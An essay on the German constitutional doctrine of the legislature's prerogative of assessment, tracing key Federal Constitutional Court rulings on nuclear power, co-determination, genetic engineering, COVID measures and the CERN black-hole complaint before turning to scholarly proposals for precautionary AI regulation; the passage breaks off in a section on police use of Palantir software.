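# The German legislature's prerogative of assessment and precautionary AI regulation

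## What is the prerogative of assessment, and where does it come from?

The prerogative of assessment (Einschätzungsprärogative) is a doctrine of German constitutional law that allows the legislature to make its own judgement of uncertain facts and forecasts, which the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) respects within limits. The doctrine addresses the problem that parliaments must vote on laws before anyone knows how a new kind of reactor will perform, how companies will behave under new rules or, more recently, what artificial intelligence will do. In Germany, the Court can later strike down such a law, and its decision may depend on facts that were unknown at the time of the vote.

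The Basic Law (Grundgesetz), Germany's constitution, requires parliament to respect basic rights such as life, property and the freedom to choose an occupation. A law that restricts one of these rights must pass the proportionality test, meaning that it must pursue a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and not excessive. Almost every step of the test depends on facts. A law is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim, which requires a prediction about cause and effect. It is necessary if no milder measure would work equally well, which requires comparing its effects with those of a law that parliament never passed. In *Der Sachverhalt der Normenkontrolle*, a study of how courts handle the facts behind legislation, Bethge (2020) concludes that one can hardly overstate the importance of such factual assumptions.

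Nobody disputes that the Court may settle these facts itself, as Hwang (2009) notes in *Die Begründung der gesetzgeberischen Einschätzungsspielräume aus den Grenzen der verfassungsgerichtlichen Rechtsanwendung*, and its governing statute obliges it to take evidence. In 1970 Hans Dichgans, a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag (the federal parliament), proposed binding the Court to parliament's findings of fact except in cases of abuse. A year later Klaus Jürgen Philippi published a study of the Court's first 25 volumes of decisions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the judges handled facts well, possibly better than the legislature. Fritz Ossenbühl joined this debate with a 1976 essay written for the Court's 25th anniversary, and Bethge lists him among those who took up Philippi's finding. The essay's title names two objects of review, findings of fact and forecasts,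 which pose different problems because experts can often establish what has already happened, but no evidence can establish what a law will do.

### Uncertain facts and policy choices

Marius Raabe, whom Hwang quotes, defines the latitude as the legislature's competence, when it passes a law, to fix an uncertain empirical statement as the premise on which review of that law against basic rights must rest. The prerogative therefore determines whose premise the proportionality test uses, but a law can still fail the test on parliament's own premise.

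This differs from freedom over policy. The legal theorist Robert Alexy calls the first "epistemic discretion" and the second "structural discretion". Structural discretion covers whatever the constitution neither commands nor forbids. Epistemic discretion arises when it is unclear what the constitution commands or forbids, often because the answer depends on a fact that nobody can establish. A parliament setting a speed limit, for example, makes a policy choice about whether quiet streets matter more than fast journeys, but whether the limit will reduce accidents is a question of fact. Epistemic discretion is more troubling for a court because structural discretion stops at the constitutional boundary, while a parliament that supplies the factual premise has some influence over where that boundary lies. Alexy therefore argues that the more heavily a law interferes with a basic right, the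 more certain its premises must be.

Why parliament should have this prerogative is disputed. The prevailing view, in Hwang's account, rests on democracy: voters elect parliament, so judges should hold back when the facts are uncertain. Hwang finds this argument inadequate. The Basic Law set up a powerful constitutional court to control elected majorities, and that control also protects democracy, so democracy alone cannot determine where the control should stop. Hwang instead starts from the difference between judges, who apply an existing norm to a particular case, and legislators, who write general rules for an open future. If the constitutional text sets a concrete factual condition, judges have a norm to apply and can check the facts closely. In Hwang's example, a decision on geriatric nursing, the Court left the federal parliament no latitude on the constitutional condition that a federal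 rule be necessary. Without such a condition in the text, judges have little to go on. On the democratic account, parliament's latitude shrinks mainly as the interference with rights becomes more severe, whereas on Hwang's account uncertainty is itself a reason for latitude.

### Kalkar, 8 August 1978

The German Atomic Energy Act requires a licence to build or run a plant that produces or splits nuclear fuel. Under section 7(2), authorities may grant one only if the applicant takes every necessary precaution against damage in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. On 18 December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial permit for the SNR-300 at Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor designed to produce more fissile material, chiefly plutonium, than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued, and the case became the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kalkar Case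 1* (1978).

The farmer lost at first instance, but the higher administrative court in Münster was more sympathetic because producing and recycling plutonium had such large implications for public safety and citizens' rights. It invoked the parliamentary-decision requirement (Wesentlichkeitslehre), under which parliament itself must settle the questions essential to basic rights, and found that section 7 did not settle them for breeder reactors. An abstract of its ruling, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), lists the grounds as separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. The federal government replied that the Münster judges had stretched the requirement too far and misjudged what breeder technology would lead to. A Chinese translation of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's full decision, *快滋生反應器核電廠案* (1978), outlines the government's argument.

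The Court agreed that whether to permit nuclear energy is an essential decision that only the legislature may take, because it affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But it held that parliament had already taken that decision in the Atomic Energy Act, and that the decision included breeders. The Act did not also have to declare that parliament was ready to accept the resulting risks, since parliament bears political responsibility for them anyway.

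The remaining complaint was that section 7 was too vague. The Court compared three formulas that legislators use for technical safety. A law can refer to generally recognised technical rules, so that officials only need to find out what most practitioners think, but practitioners' opinion lags behind new technology. It can refer to the state of the art, which removes the need for general recognition but makes the facts harder for officials and judges to establish. Or it can refer to existing scientific knowledge, as section 7 does, which ties the standard to the newest findings. All three leave part of the legislature's work to agencies and courts. The Court approved of that here because a fixed numerical standard, even if one could be written, would become outdated and leave people less safe, whereas an open term keeps up with the science. The Court called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental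 rights".

The same reasoning covers residual risk (Restrisiko), the chance of harm that remains after every required precaution. Section 7 does not allow a plant to cause residual damage, but it allows a licence even though nobody can exclude future damage with absolute certainty. The tolerable probability falls as the possible harm gets worse, and the executive has to keep adjusting the safety measures. In the decision's best-known passage, which Nuklearia's campaign leaflet *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018) reprints in German, the court reasons that demanding rules that exclude every danger to basic rights with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any official approval of technology. Estimates based on "practical reason" have to suffice. Uncertainties beyond that threshold are inescapable, and all citizens must bear them as "socially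 adequate" burdens.

This formula does not specify how low a probability must be to count as residual. Lawyers also argued over the vocabulary for years. Marburger (1981) complained of a deplorable variety of terms in nuclear law, with some writers preferring "Risikorest" (remainder of risk) to "Restrisiko". He also pointed out that the ordinary legal concept of danger already combines the probability of harm with its possible extent, so even a remote possibility can count as a danger in exceptional cases. If so, dangers the state must prevent and residual risks everyone must tolerate lie on one scale, and someone has to choose where to draw the line between them.

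The Münster judges had predicted that industrial use of breeder reactors would bring dangerous constraints. The Court declined to adopt that prediction, answering that "only the future will show" whether the technology is useful or harmful. The Kalkar reactor was a prototype, and a decision on large-scale use would not come before the 1990s. Taking evidence would have served little purpose, since the questions concerned political developments of the most general kind. In such a situation, parliament and government are responsible for the decision, and judges may not substitute their own assessment for the political one, because "legal criteria for such decisions do not exist".

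This deference came with a condition. Where reasonable doubts are possible, every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise dangers in time and counter them by constitutional means, and new developments may oblige parliament to re-examine its original decision. If some probability of the feared dangers emerges, parliament must act again. However, the responsible political organs judge whether that probability exists, which weakens the condition by giving parliament a large say in when its duty begins.

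### The co-determination judgment, 1 March 1979

Kalkar contains much of the doctrine's substance, but the Court set it out systematically seven months later, in a judgment on a dispute about company boards. Bethge treats that judgment as the foundation of the prerogative of assessment, which has since become the main concept the Court uses to deal with the facts behind a law.

The Co-determination Act of 4 May 1976 covers companies that normally have more than 2,000 employees. It gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management and has 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce. The shareholders' side has slightly more power, because its members elect the chair alone if no candidate wins a two-thirds majority, and the chair has two votes if a vote is tied and the second vote on the same matter is also tied.

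Nine companies and 29 employers' associations brought constitutional complaints, and a shareholders' association brought another. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer* reports that their case rested largely on a prediction. They expected the shareholders' members to avoid open conflict, which would make the casting vote worthless and produce parity in practice, or more than parity counting the powers of works councils. Companies would then function badly, market principles would weaken, and employers' associations would lose their independence from the unions they bargain with. The Act's defenders predicted the reverse, arguing that experience suggested co-determination helped companies to function and that employees had their own strong interest in investment that secured their jobs.

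The Bundesverfassungsgericht first rejected the parity claim, because the casting vote gave shareholders a slight but real advantage. It then conceded that nobody could say how the Act would work, which depended on whether the two sides in each company would cooperate, and on resource shortages, new technologies, growth and changing social attitudes. The court concluded that uncertainty cannot stop parliament from legislating, even on matters of great consequence. But it also held that uncertainty alone does not exempt parliament's forecasts from judicial review, since every forecast contains a judgement of probability, and parliament can and must show what that judgement rests on.

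How far the prerogative reaches depends in particular on the nature of the subject matter, the possibility of forming a sufficiently reliable judgement, and the weight of the legal interests at stake. The Court identified three levels of review in its earlier case law.

| Level of review | When parliament's assessment fails | Earlier decisions the Court cited |
|---|---|---|
| Evident-error review (Evidenzkontrolle) | Only if it is obviously wrong | The treaty with East Germany (1973), a stabilisation fund for wine (1974), road haulage (1975) |
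| Tenability review (Vertretbarkeitskontrolle) | If parliament neglected available material or judged it indefensibly | Flour mills (1968 and 1975), foreign-trade safeguards (1971) |
| Intensive review (intensivierte inhaltliche Kontrolle) | If it does not survive the judges' own examination of its substance | Pharmacies (1958), health-insurance doctors (1960), medicines (1964), abortion (1975), life imprisonment (1977) |

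Economic regulation does not automatically get lenient review. The bottom row includes the pharmacy case, which was about who may open a pharmacy, alongside the abortion and life imprisonment cases, which concern life and liberty.

The Court applied these factors to the 1976 Act. The Act changed the economic order substantially, but it dealt with conditions that shift faster than most. It regulated part of a complex system that depended on developments outside Germany and could not be reliably assessed. Interests such as life or personal liberty were not at stake. Parliament therefore did not have to foresee the effects with sufficient probability, let alone certainty. The Court left open whether evident-error review would have been enough, since the forecast passed the stricter tenability review.

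Tenability review requires parliament to use all the sources of knowledge available to it, so that it can estimate a law's effects as reliably as possible, and to judge that material appropriately and defensibly. The Court started with past experience, the best evidence of what a law will do. Foreign experience was no help, but Germany had had full parity in coal and steel for more than twenty years, and a weaker scheme under a 1952 statute that gave employees a third of the seats. An expert commission set up in 1968 had spent two years studying both, with hearings and a written survey of many companies. The Court admitted that coal and steel might be a poor guide, because it was a small group of firms with an unusual structure. But the commission had concentrated on steel, which was more like other industries, and full parity there had not made companies unable to function, so a law that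 left shareholders slightly ahead could hardly be expected to do so.

The commission's recommendations came next, and they agreed with the Act in its main features though not in every detail. The parliamentary hearings came last. A Bundestag committee had questioned representatives of unions, employers and companies, as well as twelve legal scholars, and parliament had changed the government's bill in response. The forecast was tenable on this record, and it would stay tenable even if it later turned out wholly or partly wrong. In that case, parliament would have to correct the law.

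The Court described these demands as more a matter of procedure, which makes sense because anyone could check whether parliament had looked at the coal and steel record, even though the forecast could not yet be checked against events. Meeting the demands also satisfied the requirement that the forecast be tenable in substance. Still, the comparison with coal and steel is an argument about substance, and a forecast that ignored contrary experience would presumably have failed regardless of how many hearings parliament had held. Scholars still disagree on how binding the procedural side is. Bethge discusses a "compensation model" in which parliament is given latitude in return for actually making an assessment, and does not read the 1979 judgment as establishing a general review of legislative procedure.

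Reiner Schmidt, a law professor in Augsburg, criticized the judgment early on in *Das Mitbestimmungsgesetz auf dem verfassungsrechtlichen Prüfstand* (1980). He found the procedural rules new and convincing, but not their use in this case. Until then, he argued, the Court had allowed the legislature latitude in its forecasts about economic goals and the usefulness of a means, but not about how severely a law interferes with basic rights. To apply tenability review, the Court had to treat the Act like the market-steering statutes on mills or wine, although the Act was a lasting framework for company law. Schmidt thought the judges had so much material that they could have assessed it themselves. He added that if "practical reason" was a sufficient standard for nuclear reactors, it should also be sufficient for the economy.

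The point about classification is strong, because the Court relied heavily on "subject matter" in 1979 but gave no test for it. On Hwang's reading, the case law up to 2009 does not supply one either. The Court has mostly based the strictness of its review on the importance of the basic right and the severity of the interference, and it remains unclear when the other two factors make a difference.

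### What the two decisions leave open

In Kalkar, the Court upheld a law that permitted a risky technology, despite the farmer's complaint that the state had done too little. The decision establishes that parliament need not insist on absolute safety, but it does not establish when parliament may insist on more safety than the evidence so far supports. A ban or a strict licensing rule restricts the basic rights of people who want to use the technology, so the proportionality test applies, and the Court did not apply that test to a restriction of nuclear power in Kalkar. This difference weakens an argument that could be made from the decision, that judges who lack the criteria to overrule an optimistic assessment also lack them for a pessimistic one.

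The 1979 judgment did concern a restriction, but the disputed forecast was about the law's own effects, specifically whether companies would still function once employees sat on the board. Parliament was not claiming that the law was needed to prevent an uncertain catastrophe. The Court also said expressly that life and personal liberty were not at stake, which leaves the third factor ambiguous. Heavier interests call for stricter review, but the formula does not specify whose interests count. If the law itself endangers life or liberty, stricter review protects the people it burdens. But when parliament restricts a business to protect lives, the heavy interest supports the restriction, and stricter review would make that interest harder to protect.

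## When may parliament restrict a technology before harm is proven, and when must it act?

On 24 November 2010 the Court ruled on a law that burdened people who grew genetically modified crops. The law was precautionary in the full sense, meaning that it restricted an activity before anyone had established its danger.

### Genetically modified crops

The government of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt had asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the Genetic Engineering Act. Pollen from modified plants can fertilise crops on neighbouring land, and once modified genes have spread, it may be impossible to remove them. The Court noted at the outset that the risks and benefits were still in dispute (Federal Constitutional Court, 2010). Parliament had nevertheless tightened the Act in 2004, partly to carry out a European directive, before loosening parts of it in 2008.

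A register recorded where genetically modified crops grew. Farmers had to notify a federal office at least three months before sowing. The office published the organism, the plot and its size online, but gave out names and addresses only to people who could show a justified interest. Anyone who handled approved modified products commercially had to take precautions against substantial harm to health, the environment and neighbours' crops, follow good professional practice, and have suitable knowledge and equipment. These duties of care let the authorities step in before a specific danger existed, which was earlier than police law allowed. Growers were also liable without fault if, for example, their pollen forced a neighbour to label a harvest as genetically modified. If several growers might have caused the loss and nobody could tell which one had, all were liable.

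Saxony-Anhalt argued that the rules violated growers' occupational freedom, their property and their control over personal data. It also argued that liability would deter field research and that the register would lead activists to the fields. The Court accepted that the duties of care were a considerable burden and that the register was a serious one, but it upheld every provision.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), genetic engineering intervenes in "the elementary structures of life", and its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. Because scientists had not yet established the long-term consequences, parliament had a "particular duty of care". It had to balance the interests of growers against those of everyone else and comply with Article 20a of the Basic Law, which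 obliges the state to protect natural resources out of responsibility for future generations. The Court therefore treated scientific uncertainty as a reason for the Act's rules.

The Federal Constitutional Court applied this reasoning even to modified crops that had already passed a safety assessment. Officials approve such a crop for the market only if they expect it to cause no unjustifiable harm to health or the environment. The Court held that parliament could still add precautions that apply after approval, because an approval is itself a forecast and cannot exclude harm that nobody foresaw.

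It is harder to say what the particular duty of care requires of a parliament that has done less. The Federal Constitutional Court did not need to list steps that parliament must take, because parliament had already acted. The one hint in the press release is the Court's remark that parliament would have risked failing in its responsibility for natural resources if it had not extended the Act to products accidentally mixed with modified organisms. So, at least where Article 20a applies, the duty can be a reason to pass stricter law as well as a justification for it.

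The judgment does not show that a ban would have survived, because use of approved crops remained legal. The Federal Constitutional Court stressed that the Act did not require absolutely certain precautions, which could have amounted to a prohibition. Authorities could require only what was necessary and reasonable in each case. However, the Court considered the Act's aims important enough to justify even limits on who may enter an occupation, which German law allows less readily than rules on how to practise one.

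### Withdrawing consent to nuclear power

Parliament may also change its mind about a risk it has already accepted. In 2002 it decided to phase out nuclear power and limited how much more electricity each plant could produce. Owners could transfer these volumes to newer plants, and the law set no closing dates. In autumn 2010 a new majority added enough volume to extend the plants' lives by 12 years on average. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. By the end of July parliament had cancelled the extension and, for the first time, set fixed closing dates.

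The nuclear subsidiaries of three of Germany's four largest energy suppliers, together with one plant operator, challenged the faster nuclear phase-out that followed the Fukushima accident. The accident had not made German reactors more dangerous, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that parliament could use it as an occasion to speed up the phase-out "even without any new findings as to dangers". In Kalkar, the court had declined to overrule parliament's acceptance of nuclear risk. The 2016 judgment gives parliament similar freedom to stop accepting that risk, which partly fills the gap that Kalkar left on restrictions.

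The law still failed in two respects, both financial. The fixed closing dates prevented two of the complainants from using up substantial parts of their 2002 electricity volumes within their own corporate groups. Some companies had also invested in their plants because they relied on the 2010 extension, and a few months later parliament made those investments worthless or less valuable without compensation. The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to repair the law and left the closing dates in force in the meantime.

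The court did not order compensation for the cancelled 12 years themselves, since the companies had only limited grounds to expect that they would keep them. The companies were also in a weaker position than owners who face a sudden exit, because they had not challenged the basic decision of 2002 and knew that production would end. The closure was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything. But a law that takes away specific property interests without transferring them faces a stricter proportionality test, and parliament must always consider whether it owes a settlement. Parliament may therefore have to pay if it encourages investment in a technology and then restricts it, even if it is right about the risk.

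### How much evidence a severe restriction needs

Both cases were mainly about businesses, research and property. In April 2021 parliament restricted the daily life of the whole population with the "federal emergency brake" (Bundesnotbremse) against COVID-19. If a city or district's seven-day total exceeded 100 new infections per 100,000 residents on three consecutive days, people there had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., with exceptions for work, emergencies and similar needs. A household could meet only one other person at a time. The rules expired on 30 June, and the Court rejected the complaints against them on 19 November.

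*Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)*, a 2021 order, contains the Federal Constitutional Court's most detailed account of what parliament must know before it acts. Judges review both parliament's assessment of the danger and the reliability of the information behind it. If a measure seriously interferes with basic rights, parliament may not simply resolve uncertainty against the people affected. But if parliament is protecting important constitutional interests and the science is still tentative, a tenable assessment of the available evidence is enough.

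The Court's decision on contact restrictions helps answer a question that the co-determination judgment left open, which is whose interests determine how strict the review should be. The Court considered the interests on both sides. The restrictions weighed heavily on family life and personal freedom, which favoured stricter review, but they protected life and health, and the Court saw no reason to go beyond tenability review. It noted that the French constitutional council, by contrast, had looked only for evident errors in similar cases.

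The evidence that passed this test was substantial. Parliament had given the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, the permanent task of collecting and evaluating data on infectious diseases. In its report of 22 April 2021, the date of the Act, the institute rated the risk to the population as very high. More than 12% of tests were positive, 5,049 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care, and a more transmissible variant had become dominant. A Bundestag committee had heard experts. Specialists disagreed about the danger and the right response, but the Federal Constitutional Court emphasised that no one had at any point presented reliable findings that the danger was minimal or non-existent.

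Parliament needed less evidence that each measure would work. A measure is suitable if it could possibly achieve its aim, and judges assess this from parliament's position at the time. The Court questioned outside experts, and 12 institutions replied. Several stressed how little anyone knew about where and when people caught the virus, but all agreed that fewer contacts meant fewer infections. This agreement was enough, even without unequivocal proof of each rule's effect. However, the Court held that parliament may consider extensive curfews, the harshest measure, only in situations of "extreme danger".

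The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, objects that such "hands-off" review has a much stronger effect in a pandemic, when many measures seem justifiable. The objection has force, because the less people know, the more assessments are tenable, and parliament restricts most in emergencies, when people know least. The Court relies mainly on the passage of time to guard against this.

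### The duty to monitor and correct

In Kalkar and the co-determination judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court required parliament to revisit a law if the forecast behind it proved wrong. The Court made this duty more specific in 2021. Once a law's original assumptions no longer hold, the law can become unconstitutional from then on. Parliament must also look for better information. The longer a restriction rests on an uncertain forecast, the less parliament may rely on that forecast if it could have obtained sounder findings.

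The emergency brake did not test this rule, because it applied for less than ten weeks and the Robert Koch Institute was gathering data throughout. The Court expressly left open whether a longer pandemic would have required better data on the measures' effectiveness. That question would arise much sooner for a permanent law on a new technology than for a law with an expiry date.

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can enforce the duty to monitor and correct. If it is an independent constitutional duty, parliament breaches the Basic Law as soon as it stops watching a law's effects, even if the law is still defensible. If monitoring is only a condition of parliament's margin of assessment, neglect has no consequence until someone challenges the law, and then parliament can no longer rely on its old forecast. The Court's 2021 wording fits the second view better. It referred to "duties" that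 parliament might have fulfilled inadequately, but the only consequence it mentioned was a smaller margin of assessment.

The difference matters little to a company or person that a law restricts, because they can challenge the outdated restriction itself. It matters more to people who believe the law protects them too little. They have no restriction to challenge, so they must show that the constitution obliges the state to do more.

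### When the state must act

The Court derives that obligation from the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law. The state must refrain from harming people, and it also has a duty to protect (Schutzpflicht) their basic rights from dangers that others cause. The minimum-protection rule (Untermaßverbot) requires that protection to be adequate.

In practice, this limit is low. A three-judge chamber of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) summarised the case law in a decision on the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Judges can find a breach if the state has taken no protective measures, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or fall considerably short of their aim. The word "adequate" in the usual definition of the minimum-protection rule suggests a more demanding standard.

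The prerogative of assessment explains much of the difficulty of compelling parliament to act. A person who challenges an excessive law asks the Court to remove an existing rule, whereas a person who demands protection asks for a new one, and parliament could usually choose between several, such as exposure limits, a licensing scheme or liability for damage. To order one of them, judges would have to forecast how well each would work, and the prerogative leaves that kind of judgement to parliament. A claimant needs more than a forecast that is as plausible as the official one.

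On 28 February 2002, a chamber of the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected a case brought by a man who lived 20 metres from a mobile phone mast. According to Strahlentelex, a newsletter on radiation, he complained of an irregular heartbeat and hearing damage whenever he spent long periods at home. The courts in Rhineland-Palatinate had dismissed his case because the mast complied with the official limits and nothing showed that it had caused his symptoms. He then argued before the Bundesverfassungsgericht that the state was neglecting its duty to protect by trusting those limits. The Court later cited the chamber's order when it discussed precautions against purely hypothetical dangers. It also cited the order for the principle that the executive and the courts divide responsibility for judging complex, scientifically disputed questions according to what each can find out.

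### The black hole complaint

The CERN case, decided on 18 February 2010, tested the duty to protect against a feared global catastrophe. The Large Hadron Collider accelerates protons around a ring about 27 kilometres long and makes them collide. Under one theory of gravity, the planned energies could create miniature black holes. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, feared that these would grow and destroy the Earth, possibly in less than five years. She wanted Germany, a member state of CERN, to press for lower energies until someone had refuted the warning by experiment.

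Most physicists saw no danger because they expected any miniature black holes to evaporate immediately. Even stable ones seemed safe to them, since cosmic rays had always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm, and certain dense stars could not exist if such black holes could destroy celestial bodies. The scientists who disagreed claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, which depended on many uncertain premises.

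The legal standard at first seemed to favour the complainant. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that the greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. It must be possible, on the basis of science and technology, to rule out an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible possibility of catastrophe, or experts cannot completely exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

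But the chamber dismissed the complaint as inadmissible because the complainant had not shown that a danger existed at all. The state does not have to disprove a few isolated warnings, and a complainant who demands that it do so must still argue that the danger exists. The warning must be coherent and address the evidence against it, and in an advanced natural science it must also show sufficient expertise. It cannot rest on a general distrust of the laws of physics, contradict the field's accepted background knowledge, or rely on a chain of causes that was invented for the occasion and cannot be checked independently. The complainant had invoked an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", ideas that she herself said nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

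The size of the feared catastrophe did not lower these requirements. The Bundesverfassungsgericht reasoned that otherwise anyone could stop any research project by writing a suitable warning. It also distinguished the CERN case, where the existence of the danger was disputed, from Kalkar, where everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it.

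This reasoning is hard to reconcile, because it requires precautions against a possibility that experts cannot completely exclude but does not allow a complaint merely because nobody has disproved the theory behind it. The difference must lie in the quality of the argument. The chamber let the government weigh the scientific opinions, as long as it considered all tenable findings and carried out an expert risk analysis. A warning from a substantial group of specialists, with published models and answers to the main objections, would be much harder to dismiss than the one in this case. Whether it would succeed is uncertain, because the order comes from a chamber, reviews an assessment by the government rather than parliament, and leaves open whether the duty to protect covers dangers from an international organisation to which Germany belongs.

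### Between excess and neglect

Parliament may therefore decide how strictly to regulate a technology, as long as its restrictions are not excessive under the proportionality test and it provides the protection required by the minimum-protection rule. Scientific uncertainty widens this discretion in both directions, because parliament can restrict a technology without proof of harm, but a citizen without such proof usually cannot force parliament to restrict it.

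A failed claim for protection therefore does little to settle what parliament may do voluntarily. In the mobile phone order, the court decided only that the constitution did not require stricter limits. If parliament had adopted them anyway, the network operators would have had to challenge them as disproportionate. The man beside the mast lost because reliable knowledge was lacking, and that lack would probably have counted against the operators too.

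## How do German scholars apply this latitude to AI?

The German legal debate about AI also starts from a lack of reliable knowledge. Martin Eifert, then a law professor in Berlin and a judge of the Court since 2023, calls the spread of AI an experiment that society performs on itself, under real conditions and in real time, in *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit* (2020). He concedes that modern societies always experiment with technology to some extent, but argues that AI is spreading unusually fast, through many companies that depend on one another. It gradually enters processes that people used to control, and it can also upend entire business models.

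Eifert worries that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its decisions, which makes errors and hidden discrimination hard to find. He also worries about how consistently such systems carry out their purpose. In his example, few people want the authorities to punish every driver who exceeds the speed limit, so even a sensible law could be threatening if it were enforced perfectly.

Eifert argues briefly that basic rights protect the freedom to innovate and also oblige the state to protect people from the results, and that parliament has latitude to decide how to do both. He says this latitude grows when future developments and dangers are uncertain, as they are in many areas of AI. In a footnote, he bases this on the prerogative of assessment and cites Ossenbühl's 1976 essay on judicial review of forecasts. He applies a doctrine from the age of nuclear reactors to AI without changing it,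 and he does not explain how much the latitude grows or which level of review should follow.

Eifert then warns lawyers against deriving detailed rules for AI from the constitution. The duty to protect requires that protection be sufficient, and usually several instruments could achieve this. A lawyer who argued that human dignity forbids opaque systems in hospitals, for example, would be taking away a choice that the constitution leaves to parliament. He still wants dignity, equality and privacy to guide the debate, but he regards responsibility for innovation as mainly a political task.

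The instruments Eifert recommends would also produce knowledge. In a regulatory sandbox, a company applies to test a new product for a limited time under close supervision, and agrees the test procedure and an exit plan with the authority. The authority may relax licensing rules but normally keeps customer-protection rules in force. Eifert wants what supervisors learn to reach the people who write laws. That would make it easier for parliament to fulfil its duty to monitor its laws and correct them.

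Eifert relies on other German scholars for parts of this argument, citing Mario Martini and Thomas Wischmeyer on the opacity of AI, Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem on the state's responsibility for innovation, and Christian Calliess on the duty to protect. He cites none of them for the prerogative itself. In the preface to *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, a volume in Hoffmann-Riem's honour, Eifert (2020) adds that law has a bias towards developing existing rules over inventing new ones. This may explain why he looks for answers to AI in the existing law on technology and risk.

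### The case for early rules

Eifert leaves the choice of instrument to politics, whereas Thorsten Schmidt and Silja Vöneky propose one in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021) and compare it to bank regulation. Before a company could sell a high-risk AI product or service, it would have to pay a deposit into a fund. An independent expert commission would describe scenarios in which the product causes damage, estimate the size and probability of each loss, and set the deposit with the company's finances in mind. The fund would pay for any damage. If none occurred within a period such as five to ten years, the company would get its money back. Until then, it would have to collect data on the product's effects, and the commission would reassess the risk every year. A product without a transparent safety test could not enter the market.

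They want the deposit to supplement licensing and liability, because both have failed before. German carmakers got around emissions standards in the diesel scandal, and the US aviation authority approved the Boeing 737 MAX despite fatal flaws. The threat of lawsuits did not stop American companies from selling addictive opioids. A company that causes great damage can also use a settlement or bankruptcy to limit what it pays.

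Schmidt and Vöneky think it is more dangerous to wait than to adopt such rules too early, because a state that regulates only after harm has occurred is too late to protect human rights. They point to 2010, when automated trading wiped almost $1,000 billion off US shares for several minutes. Critics could still object that the rules come too early, but the yearly reassessment makes an early mistake less harmful, because the commission can change the deposit as data come in.

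Schmidt and Vöneky extend the argument to superhuman AI, meaning a system that surpasses human intelligence, perhaps because AI systems improve themselves. They acknowledge that some experts consider this unrealistic, while others expected it by 2050. They classify it as a low-probability scenario with catastrophic impact and conclude that states should not ignore it when regulating AI. This conclusion is consistent with the failure of the CERN complaint, because they are advising states on what to do voluntarily.

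However, the deposit is poorly suited to this scenario. The scholars' definition of risk includes situations in which nobody can determine a probability, yet the commission would have to assign probabilities to its scenarios. No fund could compensate people for the end of humanity either, so protection against that danger would have to come mainly from the compulsory safety tests.

Schmidt and Vöneky argue from human rights rather than from the prerogative. They hold that every state must protect the human rights that are part of customary international law, whatever its constitution provides. They designed the deposit to fit any legal system. The duty to protect human rights gives states a reason to act, but it does not determine how closely a German court would examine the resulting law. The prerogative would matter once a company challenged the commission's scenarios.

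### Arguments for a narrower latitude

Every early rule restricts someone's freedom. Eifert insists that parliament must protect people without curtailing freedom disproportionately, which for an AI company mainly means occupational freedom. He is also concerned that heavy requirements can make it difficult for small companies to enter a market, and suggests public testing facilities to help them. Schmidt and Vöneky write that a licensing threshold set too high may keep a product off the market, while one set too low lets an unsafe product through with no money set aside for the damage.

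Freedom of research is harder to restrict than occupational freedom. The Basic Law expressly allows parliament to regulate how people practise an occupation but contains no such provision for research, so parliament may limit research only to protect other constitutional interests, such as life. The rules on genetically modified crops that the Court upheld still allowed research. A ban on training certain AI models would be much more intrusive because it would prevent some experiments.

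Dominik Klaus's *Digitales Risiko* (2025) studies risk-based regulation, which sorts technologies into classes and imposes heavier duties on the riskier ones. Most AI regulation depends on the category of risk, but Klaus objects that "risk" is a vague legal concept that erases distinctions. Traditional police law could rely on experience of what usually causes harm, but there is no such experience with new technologies, so statutes on them contain fewer substantive standards and more procedure.

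The objection matters for the proportionality test. A statute that puts a whole field of use into one high-risk class will cover some dangerous systems and many harmless ones, and evidence about the dangerous ones does not justify the burden on the rest. Parliament may generalise to some extent, as every statute does, but the broader the class, the weaker its evidence for any one system. Klaus also finds the treatment of high risks contradictory in view of the state's duties to protect, so he is not simply arguing for less regulation.

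Klaus's other main criticism is that if a statute sets only procedures, companies, standards bodies and experts decide in practice what is safe. He considers this a challenge for democracy and for the protection of basic rights, and proposes clearer, more uniform rules and more public participation. The expert commission that Schmidt and Vöneky propose is open to this criticism, because the statute would contain only the core of the scheme and the commission would work out the rest case by case. For German lawyers, this raises the issue of the parliamentary-decision requirement. The index of Klaus's book has entries for that requirement and for duties to protect, but none for the prerogative of assessment.

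### The Court on police software and self-learning systems

The Court has been strict in requiring parliaments to write precise laws when the state itself wants to use automated analysis. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought the program Gotham from the American company Palantir and ran it as "hessenDATA". It links police databases that used to be separate and searches them for connections between people, places and events. Hesse passed a statute for it in 2018, and Hamburg largely copied the text in 2019 but had not yet used it. Police in Hesse used the program in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them to prevent future crimes rather than to avert an existing danger.

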